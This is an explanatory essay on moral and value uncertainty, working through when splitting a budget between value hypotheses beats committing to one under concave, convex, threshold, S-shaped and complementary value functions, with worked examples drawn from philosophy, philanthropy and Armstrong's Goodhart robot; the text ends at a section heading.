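# Convex, Threshold and Complementary Values: When Hedging Between Value Hypotheses Serves None of Them

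## Why would uncertainty about values lead to moderation?

An agent faces value uncertainty when it has to act without knowing which account of what is good is correct. For example, a donor may be unsure whether animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, and learning more facts about animals may not settle the question. Philosophers usually call this moral uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2024) defines it as uncertainty about fundamental moral principles rather than about morally relevant facts. The entry traces the debate to the seventeenth century, when Jansenist theologians held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits were more permissive.

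People often respond to uncertainty about values with moderation, doing something for each account that might be right. This can be excellent advice, depending on how the value of a thing grows with the resources spent on it.

### One budget, two value hypotheses

Suppose an agent has a budget of one unit of some resource, such as money or time, and is unsure between two value hypotheses, A and B. A value hypothesis is one candidate account of what is good, written as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. The agent's credence in a hypothesis is the probability it gives to that hypothesis being right. Its credence is p in A and 1 − p in B. The agent spends a share x of the budget on what is good according to A and 1 − x on what is good according to B. It commits if it gives one hypothesis the whole budget, and hedges if it divides the budget between them.

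Write u(x) for the value a hypothesis assigns to receiving a share x, on a scale where nothing scores 0 and the whole budget scores 1. The expected utility of a division is then the average of the two scores, with the credences as weights:

p · u(x) + (1 − p) · u(1 − x)

Putting both hypotheses on one scale is contested. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) note in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* that maximising this average makes sense only if one can compare a unit of value under one theory with a unit under another. The set-up here assumes that the full budget matters equally under A and B.

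An option is Pareto-optimal if no other available option scores higher under one hypothesis without scoring lower under another. This is a very weak requirement, and it does not by itself recommend compromise. If more resources are always better, every way of spending the whole budget is Pareto-optimal, including putting it all toward either hypothesis. The agent needs to know the shape of u to choose among these options.

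| Shape | Example of u(x) | Value of half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Concave (diminishing returns) | √x | 0.707 |
| Linear (constant returns) | x | 0.5 |
| Convex (increasing returns) | x² | 0.25 |
| Threshold (nothing below a minimum amount) | 0 below x = 0.6, and 1 from there on | 0 |

If utility is a square root function and the agent gives A and B equal credence, committing to one scores 1 if that hypothesis is right and 0 if the other is, for an expected utility of 0.5. An even split scores 0.707 under either hypothesis, so it does better on average and carries no risk.

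If an agent that has committed its whole budget to A moves one per cent of it to B, its score drops from 1 to 0.995 under A and rises from 0 to 0.1 under B. The gain is twenty times the loss, so the agent should make the move even if its credence in B is only 5 per cent.

With square-root values, any hypothesis with positive credence gets something, though it may not be much. The best share for A is p² / (p² + (1 − p)²), which is 80 per cent of the budget at a credence of two thirds and almost 99 per cent at a credence of 0.9. So expected utility does not in general support the proportional split, which gives each hypothesis a share equal to its credence. At a credence of 0.9, the proportional split has an expected utility of 0.885, slightly below the 0.9 from committing to A outright.

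On a plot of the score under A against the score under B, the possible divisions of a square-root budget form a quarter circle that bulges towards the corner where both scores would be high. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use nearly this shape, with two extreme options that score (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a compromise that scores (0.7, 0.7). An agent that averages the scores, weighted by credence, should take the compromise as long as neither credence exceeds 0.7.

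Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, reasons this way. Its *Worldview Diversification* explains why it divides its money among four worldviews, or sets of assumptions, centred on global health, catastrophic risk, scientific progress and animals. Each has a limited stock of highly cost-effective projects, so a funder that backed only one would end up paying for its weaker projects while strong ones elsewhere went unfunded. According to the same page, smaller donors can sensibly focus on a single area, which fits the theory because they give too little for returns to diminish noticeably. The funder puts more weight, however, on the claim that the worldviews may have no common scale than on diminishing returns. Without a common scale, there is no expected utility to maximise.

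### What happens when returns are constant

Uncertainty alone does not justify a split. With linear values, the expected utility is p·x + (1 − p)(1 − x), which is a straight line in x and so reaches its maximum at one end. If p is above one half, the agent should give everything to A. If p is exactly one half, all divisions are equally good.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a donor, James, who is torn between a charity for the poor and a charity for animals because he does not know how to weigh the two kinds of good. People in his position often feel a strong pull towards dividing the money, even where the returns to each charity look roughly constant. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that either the values are not really linear or the pull is a mistake. They also argue that if James only wanted to be fair to both moral theories in expectation, he should be just as happy to toss a weighted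 coin and give the whole sum to the winning charity. They doubt that people who want to split would be content with the coin. If they are right, these people want both causes to actually receive money.

The all-or-nothing result looks more alarming when the agent is a powerful machine, because it resembles a failure known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. A university department that rewards the number of papers will get more papers and, at some point, worse research. In a small model in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, the true value of the world is happiness plus beauty, and limited resources constrain the two together. The best reachable world has 3.32 of each. An optimiser that measures only happiness pushes on to 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which is worse than a starting point of 3 of each. In experiments described in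 *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), optimising an imperfect proxy past some critical point often led to worse results on the true objective.

Neth's model also shows that diminishing returns need not come from the values themselves. Value in the model is a linear sum, but returns diminish because each further unit of happiness or beauty takes twice as many resources as the one before. An agent deciding whether to hedge should therefore look at the value it gets per unit of resource.

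### Armstrong's robot

In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) argues that some behaviour that looks like a Goodhart failure is in fact optimal, and that our fear of it contains information about our values. His example is a robot that can move one square left or right each turn, or stay put. The reward function U_L gives it 1 for every turn it spends in the left square, and U_R gives it 1 for every turn in the right square. The robot has 50.1 per cent credence in U_L and 49.9 per cent in U_R, and it cannot find out more (a robot that could learn would often do better to learn first). Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever, so a difference of 0.2 percentage points in credence makes U_R irrelevant.

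Armstrong claims that an agent which cares only about U_R would accept this policy if asked far enough in advance. Suppose the agent must choose the policy of a robot that will be uncertain between U_R and one rival. The two functions are mutually exclusive (whenever one yields reward, the other yields none), and U_R is equally likely to end up with the higher or the lower credence. If the robot pursues the more probable function, U_R has a one-half chance of yielding 1 per turn, for an average of 0.5. If the robot alternates between the squares, it spends turns crossing the middle and earns reward under U_R on only one turn in four, for an average of 0.25. So before the credences are known, the agent prefers that the robot pursue the more probable function. Once it learns that U_R has a credence of 49.9 per cent, it would want the robot to go right, or failing that to alternate.

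The argument is sound, but the advance agreement only supports concentrating on one function, whichever it is. As Armstrong points out, the U_R agent would be equally happy, in advance, for the robot to pursue the more probable function, pursue the less probable one, or pick one at random, since all three policies give it the same even chance. The reason to concentrate on the more probable function is that it is more likely to be right.

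Why, then, does the outcome feel so wrong? Armstrong's answer is that the cases people worry about differ from the robot's in several respects.

A system may simply pursue its most probable reward function when it should maximise the credence-weighted average. In the robot's world, both rules choose the left square. Suppose we add two squares, one with a reward of 0.7 under U_L and 0.5 under U_R, and another with those numbers reversed. The most probable function still favours the left square, which has an expected reward of 0.501, but the average favours the first new square, at about 0.6. Where such gains from trade exist, even a robot that naively maximises the average reaches a tolerable outcome. This can fail when the values are antagonistic. If the best square for U_L has a reward of 1.5 under U_L and -0.1 under U_R, the robot goes there, and the reward under U_R is lower than if the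 robot had done nothing. Armstrong's example of antagonistic values is keeping people happy and negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering counts.

A more serious difference is that the right reward function may start at a disadvantage. Human values are complicated, so a learning process that favours simple explanations will give them low credence or leave them out of the list of candidates. The advance agreement then loses the even chance it depends on. Armstrong regards this as probably the most important of these problems. Curvature in the utility functions cannot solve it, because a hypothesis missing from the list has zero weight.

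The right function may also be harder to satisfy than its rivals. Making people's lives flourish is much harder than raising a variable labelled "flourishing", and an agent that maximises the average will put its effort into whichever function rises fastest. Armstrong proposes rescaling the functions so that none gains weight merely by reaching large numbers.

### Adding diminishing returns

The remaining explanation is the shape of the values. Armstrong changes the rewards so that a robot that has already spent n turns in a square gets 1/(log n + 1) for the next turn there, instead of a constant 1. He also adds a discount rate, so later rewards count for a little less. Without one there is no best policy, because the robot would want to spend infinitely many turns on the left and after that infinitely many on the right. With these changes, the best policy visits both squares infinitely often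 for any discount rate and any credences above zero.

The reason is the same one that favoured the even split. As the robot stays on the left, each further turn there adds less value, and the value of staying permanently falls towards zero, while the first turn on the right keeps its full value. Eventually crossing becomes worthwhile, and after a long enough stay on the right, the robot crosses back for the same reason.

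"Infinitely often" can still mean very seldom. If we ignore the discount and the turn lost in crossing, and count a first visit as worth 1, then at credences of 50.1 and 49.9 per cent the right square becomes the better bet almost at once. At 90 and 10 per cent, that takes about 3,000 turns on the left. At 99 and 1 per cent, it takes around 10⁴² turns, more than any robot could complete. Returns that diminish this slowly help a hypothesis that is nearly as probable as its rival, but in practice do nothing for an improbable one.

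Still, Armstrong plausibly suggests that people fear Goodhart outcomes partly because they are tacitly aware that their values have diminishing returns, while the models they reason with are linear. He thinks they need not fear these outcomes unduly if a designer writes the diminishing returns into the utility functions, includes the right function among the candidates without penalising it, puts the functions on a common scale and maximises the average.

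Armstrong's earlier post, *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), works through a larger case. An agent has a budget of 1,000 to spread over 1,005 variables. It knows five that people care about, and it knows that they also care about 100 of the others, but not which 100. Each variable has diminishing returns, so an investment of 200 raises it only to about 14. If the agent is told to maximise the five known variables, it puts 200 into each and nothing into the others. If it is told to maximise the expected average of everything people care about, it also invests in the unknown variables, but less in each, because each has only a one-in-ten chance of mattering. Some of the variables are "stiff", meaning they need 40 times the investment to reach the same level, and these still stay close to zero. Armstrong was not satisfied with that result, because the neglected variables very probably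 include something people care about.

His later examples of what a linear model leaves out raise a similar doubt. He writes that a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not equivalent to an ideal one. Diminishing returns can explain this. If the value of each good is the square root of its amount, then starting from one unit of each, doubling friendship and removing fun lowers the total from 2 to 1.41. But one may equally think that friendship is worth very little without any fun, which would make the two goods complementary. He also says that a universe with no human-like beings is a failure, not just the zero point of a linear scale, which sounds more like a minimum that the world has to meet.

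The argument for splitting resources depends on each hypothesis gaining the most from the first units it receives, so that a small share does more good under a hypothesis that has nothing than under one that is well supplied. Values that are "not linear" don't guarantee this. If the first units bring the least, the same expected-utility calculation favours committing to one hypothesis.

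## What happens to a split when returns increase or a minimum must be reached?

Suppose again that an agent has put its whole budget on A, but that a share x is now worth x² instead of √x. If the agent moves one per cent of the budget to B, the score under A drops from 1 to 0.9801 and the score under B rises from 0 to 0.0001. The loss is 199 times the gain. The move raises the expected score only if the agent's credence in B is above 99.5 per cent, and in that case the agent should give B the whole budget.

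When returns increase, the first one per cent of B's share is the least productive, which rules out small steps away from commitment. A short proof rules out large steps too.

### Why the best division lies at an end point

A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line joining two of its points. On the scale used here, nothing scores 0 and the whole budget scores 1, so the graph of a convex u lies on or below the diagonal between those two points. A share x is therefore worth at most x under A, and the remaining share 1 − x is worth at most 1 − x under B. Putting both facts into the formula for expected utility gives

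p · u(x) + (1 − p) · u(1 − x) ≤ p · x + (1 − p) · (1 − x)

The right-hand side is what the same division would yield if values were linear, and with linear values no division beats committing to the more probable hypothesis. Commitment yields the same whether u is linear or convex, so no division beats it when u is convex either. If u is strictly convex, every division does worse than commitment.

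The same result follows from the shape of the expected utility. The term p · u(x) is convex in x. The term for B is the mirror image of a convex function, so it is convex too, and the sum of two convex functions is convex. A convex curve never rises above the straight line joining its ends, so its highest point is at one of them. This argument also covers any number of hypotheses, each with a different convex function. The agent multiplies each credence by the value of the full budget under that hypothesis and puts the whole budget on the hypothesis with the largest product.

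Jensen's inequality explains both versions. For a concave function, the value of an average amount is at least as high as the average of the values, which is why the even split did better with square-root values. For a convex function, the inequality is reversed. With squared values, half the budget for certain is worth 0.25, while an even chance of the whole budget is worth 0.5.

With squared values, expected utility is lowest when A's share equals the credence in B, so with equal credences the even split is the worst division available. The loss from hedging depends on how strongly the function curves. If value grows as x¹·¹, an even split yields 0.467 instead of 0.5, and an agent with another reason to hedge might well accept that loss. If value grows as x³, the even split yields 0.125.

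A plot of the score under A against the score under B shows how much a split loses. Squared values give a curve that bends towards the corner where both scores are zero, whereas the square-root case gives a quarter circle that bends away from it. An even split scores (0.25, 0.25), while the midpoint of the straight line between the two commitments is (0.5, 0.5). Every point on the curve is still Pareto-optimal, but no credences make a point between the ends the best choice.

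Researchers in multi-objective optimisation, where options are scored on several measures at once, call such points unsupported. *ParetoChat* (2026) defines a point as unsupported if no weighted sum of the measures has its maximum there. An expected utility is such a weighted sum, with credences as the weights.

Frommann (2026) tested this numerically in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*. He took two curves of possible compromises between two costs, one bulging towards the ideal point and one bending away from it. He sampled each curve at 10,001 points and varied the weight on the first cost from 0.01 to 0.99. On the curve that bends away, minimising the weighted sum selected an end point at every weight. The balanced design on that curve has a cost of about 0.562 on both measures, while a point halfway along the straight line between the ends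 would have 0.5 on both.

A straight trade-off frontier is the borderline case. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) works through an example and finds that equal weights select every point on it. Linear values produced the same indifference at a credence of exactly one half. If the frontier bends inward at all, the two ends remain tied and every point between them is worse.

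Frommann counts the missing middle as a structural limitation of weighted sums, and it is one for an engineer who wants a balanced design. It is much less clear that an agent with squared values should regret it. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the two commitments gives each hypothesis an expected score of 0.5, twice what the even split gives. Someone like the donor James, who wants both causes to actually receive money, may reject the coin toss, but he would give up half the expected value under each hypothesis.

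### One split, five kinds of value

Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B and splits the budget proportionally, giving 60 per cent to A and 40 per cent to B. The table shows what this split achieves under five assumptions about value, and the most that any split could achieve.

| Value of a share x | Score under A | Score under B | Expected utility of the 60/40 split | Best expected utility of any division |
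|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 0.775 | 0.632 | 0.718 | 0.721 |
| x | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.6 |
| x² | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.6 |
| 1 from x = 0.7 on, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 from x = 0.4 on, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Committing to A gives 0.6 in every row, because the full budget always scores 1 under A and 0 under B. The split gives anything from 0 to 1 with the same credences and budget, so these alone are not enough to judge a plan like "I am 60 per cent sure, so I will divide it 60/40."

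With square-root values, the proportional split is close to the best division, which gives A about 69 per cent. With squared values, it loses more than half of what commitment would bring, and in the row with a minimum of 0.7 it loses everything. With squared values, the split is still Pareto-optimal, so one needs credences and a common scale for the two hypotheses to show that it is a poor choice. A split that falls short of both minimums is not Pareto-optimal, because moving the whole budget to A raises the score under A from 0 to 1 and leaves the score under B at 0. Even a philosopher who denies that one can compare units of value across moral theories can accept this argument.

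### When the minimum amounts fit the budget

The last two rows differ only in the size of the minimum. Suppose A's minimum is a and B's is b, and a division scores 1 under a hypothesis if it meets that hypothesis's minimum and 0 if it doesn't. If a + b is more than the budget, no division can meet both minimums, and anything given to a hypothesis whose minimum isn't met is wasted. If the budget covers either minimum alone, the agent should then meet that of the more probable hypothesis. If a + b is within the budget, some division meets both minimums and scores 1 whichever hypothesis is right.

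In that case hedging is better at any credences. Suppose that both minimums are 0.4 and the agent's credence in B is 1 per cent. Committing to A yields an expected value of 0.99 and meeting both minimums yields 1, so B should receive at least 40 per cent of the budget. With square-root values, B would receive about 0.01 per cent. Threshold values can thus support compromise far more strongly than diminishing returns do, as long as the budget can meet both minimums.

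A proportional split can still fail to meet both minimums. If both are 0.45, a 60/40 split leaves B short and yields 0.6, while an even split would yield 1. Each hypothesis's share should depend on its minimum, and the credences matter only if some minimum can't be met.

*Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?* (Chung, 2016) examines an example of this pattern that Frankfurt used against economic egalitarianism, the view that equality matters in itself. Ten people each need five units of a resource to survive, and there are forty units. An equal division gives everyone four units, and all ten die. Giving five units each to eight people saves eight. Chung points out that the example depends on scarcity as well as on the threshold, because with fifty units an equal division would save everyone.

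If we replace the ten people with ten equally probable value hypotheses, the equal division has an expected utility of 0, the division that serves eight of them has 0.8, and committing to a single hypothesis has only 0.1. So when an even hedge fails, the best alternative may be to hedge across fewer hypotheses.

Chung's own objection to Frankfurt concerns his choice of threshold. Frankfurt wants as many people as possible to have enough to be reasonably content, which takes more than bare survival. In Chung's example, contentment takes from six units for the most modest person to twelve for the most demanding. Forty units can then make six people content, at 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8 units, while the other four starve. Giving five units each to eight people would have kept two more alive. Chung thinks the first outcome is hardly justifiable. An agent with value hypotheses therefore needs to be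 careful about which thresholds its utility function includes. If an account of value has a lower step at survival and a higher one at contentment, a function that records only the higher step will assign no value to keeping eight people alive but not content.

Minimums of different sizes can also leave the most probable hypothesis with nothing. Suppose A has a credence of 0.4 and needs 0.7 of the budget, B has 0.35 and needs 0.55, and C has 0.25 and needs 0.45. Serving A leaves 0.3, which is too little for either of the others, so the expected utility is 0.4. Serving B and C uses the whole budget and yields 0.6. *Stochastic Network Utility Maximization with Unknown Utilities* (2020), which studies how to divide a resource among options with different minimums, has a similar example, where the best division is 0, 0.55 and 0.45 and the top-ranked option gets nothing.

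This work also covers minimums that the agent has to learn by trial. It calls some cases "hopeless" because the agent would have to estimate the minimums exactly to find the best division. A budget that exactly covers the minimums is one such case. In the last row of the table, the 60/40 split gives B exactly its minimum. If that minimum is really 0.41, B gets nothing of value and the expected utility falls from 1 to 0.6. An even split would have left each hypothesis a margin of 0.1.

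### From a sharp minimum to an S-shaped curve

An agent will rarely know a minimum exactly. When it doesn't, the expected value of an amount x is the probability that the minimum is no higher than x. If the minimum is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and the whole budget, a share x has a probability x of being enough, so expected value is linear in x. If the minimum is most likely to be low, the expected value curve is concave and favours hedging. If it most likely lies somewhere in the middle, the curve is S-shaped, rising slowly, then steeply, then slowly again.

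Udell and Boyd (2014), in *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids*, call a function sigmoidal if it is convex up to some point and concave after it (they also count functions that are convex or concave throughout). One example is bandwidth for videoconferencing, which is almost useless until the connection reaches a certain rate. Extra bandwidth adds nothing once the picture arrives as fast as the camera produces it. Such a curve has increasing returns at the bottom, like the squared values, and diminishing returns at the top, like the square-root values, so the amount of money determines which case the agent faces.

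A simple function of this kind is u(x) = x²/(1 + x²). It equals 1/2 when the amount x is 1 and approaches its upper limit of 1 as x grows. Returns increase until x reaches 1/√3 (about 0.58) and diminish after that. Suppose the two hypotheses are equally probable and the budget is any amount B instead of one unit.

Committing has an expected utility of ½ · B²/(1 + B²). An even split gives each hypothesis B/2, which is worth B²/(4 + B²) under both. The even split is better when 4 + B² is less than 2 + 2B², which happens when B is above a critical budget of √2, or about 1.41.

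| Budget | Committing | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| 1.3 | 0.314 | 0.297 |
| 1.41 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.450 | 0.692 |
| 10 | 0.495 | 0.962 |

Could an uneven division beat both? With this function it cannot. Let s be the product of the two amounts, which is 0 when the agent commits and B²/4 when it splits evenly. The two scores add up to

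(B² − 2s + 2s²) / (1 + B² − 2s + s²)

As s grows from 0, this sum falls until s · B² equals (1 − s)², then rises if the range extends past that point. The sum is therefore highest at one end of the range, which is either commitment or the even split.

An agent that searches by small improvements may still settle on an even split when commitment is better. Once the budget reaches about 1.15, each half lies on the part of the curve with diminishing returns, which makes the even split a local maximum, meaning that every slightly different division is worse. Commitment is still better up to a budget of 1.41. At a budget of 1.3, for example, the even split yields 0.297 and commitment yields 0.314, but the agent would have to move to a division of about 90/10 before it saw any improvement.

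At any budget above 1.41, an agent can fall into the opposite trap and stay committed when splitting would be better. Commitment is always a local maximum with this function, because the first units moved to the other hypothesis add almost nothing. At a budget of 1.5, a committed agent has to move about 30 per cent of its money before the total rises above where it started. At a budget of 3, about 2 per cent is enough, so a moderately bold experiment would show that splitting is better. People who adjust a plan a little at a time can therefore keep a hedge or a commitment only because they started with it. With two hypotheses, they can avoid this by calculating the totals for the best split and for full commitment and comparing them.

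### How the verdict changes with the budget

*Resource allocation when projects have ranges of increasing returns* (Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2008) studies how to divide a fixed budget among projects with S-shaped returns. In one example, the first few vaccinations in a town do little to stop an infection spreading, a larger campaign protects almost everyone, and further doses add little. The paper assumes that every project's benefit counts, but multiplying each benefit by the agent's credence that it counts gives the problem an agent faces under value uncertainty.

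They show that a budget should always go to a single project if it is no larger than the amount at which value per unit of money peaks. For x²/(1 + x²), that amount is 1. Up to this point, the graph lies below the straight line from zero to the value of the full budget, which is all the end-point proof requires. So an agent with a budget of 1 or less should spend it all on the more probable hypothesis, whatever its credences.

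Above that, the best choice also depends on the credences, and a more confident agent needs a larger budget before it should hedge. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, commitment stays best up to a budget of about 1.79, after which the agent should switch to a split of roughly 64 to 36. With credences of 0.9 and 0.1, the switch comes at about 3.5. With square-root values, by contrast, the best shares are the same at every budget.

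The switch is abrupt. With equal credences and a budget just under 1.41, A receives all the money and scores 0.667 if A is right. With a slightly larger budget, A receives half and scores 0.333. Expected utility never falls as the budget grows, but an adviser who cared only about A would have good reason to prefer the smaller budget.

Other S-shaped curves have a more gradual transition. In one of Bobtcheff and colleagues' examples with two identical projects, one project should receive the whole budget up to a budget of 1. The two should receive unequal amounts between 1 and 1.225, and equal amounts above that. Within the middle range, each increase in the budget reduces the amount given to the better-funded project. Bobtcheff and colleagues also prove that once an even split between two identical projects is best, it remains best at all higher budgets.

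That order no longer holds if the projects differ in scale. In another example, the second project needs twice as much money to reach the same point on its curve but yields 1.8 times as much there. Below a budget of 1.13, the smaller project should get everything. Between 1.13 and 1.24, both should get something, and between 1.24 and 1.63, only the larger one should. Above 1.63, both should get money again, and from about 1.71 on, both amounts rise with the budget. An agent whose hypotheses differ in this way may therefore serve fewer of them when it has more money.

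When many hypotheses have identical curves and equal credences, the agent should serve as many as it can at about the amount where value per unit of money peaks, and give the rest nothing. With the value function x²/(1 + x²), that amount is one unit. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and a budget of 4. Giving everything to one yields 0.094, giving 0.4 to each of the ten yields 0.138, and giving 1 to each of four yields 0.2, the best possible result. For this value function, the agent should move from serving k hypotheses to serving k + 1 when the budget B is large enough that B² passes k(k + 1). For k = 1, this gives the critical budget of the square root of 2. The result resembles the rescue of eight people out of ten, though no sharp minimum is involved.

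Finding the best division can be very hard when the curves and credences all differ. Agrali and Geunes (2009), in *Solving knapsack problems with S-curve return functions*, show that dividing one budget among activities with S-shaped returns is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. But Udell and Boyd report a quick approximation whose possible error depends on the number of constraints and on how far the curves are from being concave, not on the number of activities. If the budget is the only constraint, the total value falls short of the best possible by at most the largest gap between any one curve and the lowest concave curve above it. An agent with a hundred hypotheses can accept an error of that size more easily than an agent with two, who can just compare the options.

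Two agents can have the same values and credences, yet the richer one should hedge and the poorer one should commit. Coefficient Giving advised that small donors may focus on a single area, on the grounds that returns hardly diminish at their scale. If returns increase at that scale, a small donor who splits does worse in expectation than one who focuses, even when the two areas are equally likely to be the right one.

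But an agent with a small budget may start further up the curve, because others may be funding the same causes. The table shows that an agent with a budget of 0.5 and equal credences should commit if it is the only donor. If others have already given one unit to each cause, committing raises one cause to 1.5 and leaves the other at 1, for an expected utility of 0.596. Splitting raises both to 1.25, for 0.610. The small donor should then split, because both causes are already past the point where returns begin to diminish.

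## Do complementary goods make compromise worse or better?

So far each value hypothesis has involved a single good, and only the amount the budget could buy has mattered. But a good outcome often requires several things at once. Goods are complementary if they are worth little without one another, as friendship and fun may be in Armstrong's example of an unbalanced universe. Economists call goods perfect complements, or Leontief complements, when only the scarcest one matters. For example, nine left shoes and one right shoe make only one pair. If we have amounts a and b of two such goods, their value is min(a, b), the smaller of the two.

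When goods are complementary, a mixture of them is worth more than the same amount of one good, unlike under increasing returns. If a and b are the amounts of left and right shoes, their value is min(a, b), which is a concave function. One unit of either kind alone is worth 0, while half a unit of each is worth 0.5. Whether mixing hypotheses loses value depends on a separate property, which is how value changes when all the goods increase together.

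### The right mix and the right amount

Suppose value is min(a, b) under hypothesis A and min(c, d) under hypothesis B. Each of the four goods costs 1 per unit, the budget is 1, and each hypothesis has a credence of one half. An agent that commits to A buys half a unit each of a and b. It scores 0.5 under A and 0 under B, for an expected utility of 0.25. An agent that splits the budget evenly buys a quarter of a unit of each good. It scores 0.25 under both hypotheses, so its expected utility is also 0.25.

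The tie is no coincidence. A share x of the budget, spent in the right proportions, buys x/2 of each good and is therefore worth x/2. These are constant returns, so the earlier verdict on linear values applies, and hedging is harmless only at equal credences. (The full budget scores 0.5 here instead of 1 because it has to pay for two goods. Doubling every score would restore the earlier scale and leave the comparison unchanged.)

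A hedge does go badly wrong when it takes only one good from each hypothesis. Suppose that according to A, a good life consists of friendship and the leisure to enjoy it, and according to B, it consists of knowledge and the freedom to act on it. A planner who splits the budget equally between leisure and knowledge scores 0 under both. This is a mistake at any credences, because the same money could have bought a balanced pair for one hypothesis or a smaller pair for each. A committee can easily make this mistake if it lets each side choose its favourite item.

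Now let value be the product ab under A and cd under B. The goods are still complementary, since a product is zero if either factor is zero. Committing to A gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under A, for an expected utility of 0.125. The even split gives 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 under each hypothesis, so its expected utility is 0.0625, half as much. A share x is now worth x²/4, a scaled-down version of the squared value function, so the end-point proof applies.

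Hedging does badly under ab because doubling both goods quadruples the value, not because the goods are complements. The square root of the product, √(ab), ranks all combinations of a and b in the same order and is also zero if either good is missing, but doubling both goods only doubles it. A share x is worth x/2 under √(ab), so at equal credences hedging does as well as committing. Perfect complements can also have any returns to scale. The agent should commit under min(a, b)² and split under √min(a, b).

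Compromise loses more value as the number of factors in a product rises. If an agent halves every input, a product of n factors falls to 1/2ⁿ of its former value, which is an eighth for three factors, about 3 per cent for five and about a tenth of 1 per cent for ten. An even split between two hypotheses with five factors each therefore achieves about 3 per cent of what committing to the correct one would achieve.

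That calculation assumes that half the money buys half of each factor. If each factor instead grows as the square root of the money spent on it, the product of n factors grows as x^(n/2), where x is the fraction of the full budget spent. Diminishing returns then cancel the effect of multiplying two factors, making value linear in spending, but only partly offset it when there are more. With five factors, half the budget yields only 18 per cent of the full value.

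### How fragile is a product?

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) suggests that the goodness of a world may come from multiplying factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, which would explain why a future that looks wonderful might still miss most of the value it could have had. A world of happy, free clones would then fall far short of the best for lack of diversity, as would a world of varied, happy, engineered drones for lack of autonomy. Similarly, chronic pain or severe depression can remove much of the value from a life that is otherwise going very well.

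The toy model in the essay, published by the research organisation Forethought, draws each factor independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For five factors, the essay reports that the average value of the future is about 0.03, the 75th percentile is 0.034 and the 99.9th percentile is about 0.48. The same assumptions imply a median of about 0.009. To show that a future can score well on average across the factors and still have little value, the essay lists six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their mean is 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

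The average of 0.03 is 1/2⁵, the same as for a halved budget, but for a different reason. Each of the five factors averages one half, and because they are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages. If all five always took the same value, still drawn evenly between 0 and 1, each would be as uncertain as before, but the average value of the future would rise to one sixth. The average product is much higher when high scores occur together. An agent that commits to one hypothesis raises all of that hypothesis's factors together, while an agent that hedges gets middling scores on every factor.

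The model leaves out a lot, including any agent or budget, and it lets every factor fall to zero. If each factor varied only between 0.5 and 1, the average value would be 0.24. It also matters whether value is the product itself or some other function that is zero whenever a factor is zero. The fifth root of the product is one such function, and it has constant returns.

Moorhouse and MacAskill do mean the stronger claim, because they define amounts of value by gambles. On their definition, the best future is more than twice as good as another future if a coin toss between the best future and extinction is preferable to getting that other future for certain. If each of five factors reaches 87 per cent of its maximum, their product is just under 0.5. Someone who accepts the product model must therefore prefer the coin toss, with its even chance of extinction, to getting this future for certain.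 If value is instead the fifth root of the product, the same future scores 0.87 and is much better than the coin toss. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that their view isn't intuitively obvious on this definition of value, but they argue that most plausible moral views are similarly demanding.

Anyone who uses the product model to argue against hedging has to accept such gambles. Pointing out that happiness without freedom is worth little isn't enough, because that is equally true of complementary goods for which hedging is harmless. Whether human values meet the stronger condition is a separate question.

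### Sharing an ingredient

In the examples above, the two hypotheses valued different goods. Suppose instead that value is min(a, c) under A and min(b, c) under B, so that both need c. An agent that commits to A still buys half a unit each of a and c, for an expected utility of 0.25. If it buys a third of a unit of each good, it gets a third under both hypotheses, for an expected utility of 0.333.

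Here the compromise does better because the agent pays for c once and it counts under both hypotheses. Equal thirds remain the best choice as long as neither credence is above two thirds. The case for compromise is stronger if the shared good is more expensive than the others. If a unit of c costs four times as much as a unit of a or b, a matched set for one hypothesis costs 5 and a set that serves both costs 6. Under each hypothesis, the compromise then achieves five sixths of what committing to that hypothesis would achieve, so the agent should commit only if one credence is above five sixths.

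| Value under A and under B | Expected utility of committing | Expected utility of a compromise |
|---|---|---|
| min(a, b) and min(c, d) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| √(ab) and √(cd) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ab and cd | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| ac and bc | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| min(a, c) and min(b, c) | 0.25 | 0.333 |

The row for ac and bc shows a product with a shared factor. The best compromise there spends half the budget on c and a quarter each on a and b, and it ties with commitment. Expected utility is c multiplied by the credence-weighted average of a and b, so dividing money between a and b is an ordinary linear problem. For products, the loss from compromise therefore depends on the number of factors in dispute. If two hypotheses each multiply five factors and share four of them, an agent with equal credences loses nothing by dividing the rest of the money between the two that differ. If they share only two,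 an even split halves three factors under each hypothesis and keeps an eighth of the value.

People who disagree about what makes a life go well are often in this favourable position today. Moorhouse and MacAskill's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) compares three views: that only conscious experience matters (hedonism), that getting what one wants is what matters, and that knowledge, friendship and beauty are good in themselves. All three now recommend fairly similar things, because money, education and health serve every one of them. The paper warns that this agreement may not last. Once a society has plenty of the shared ingredients, further improvement depends on the disputed ones, and a life engineered for the most pleasant experience could become undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires left to satisfy.

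### Hybrid goods and rival gods

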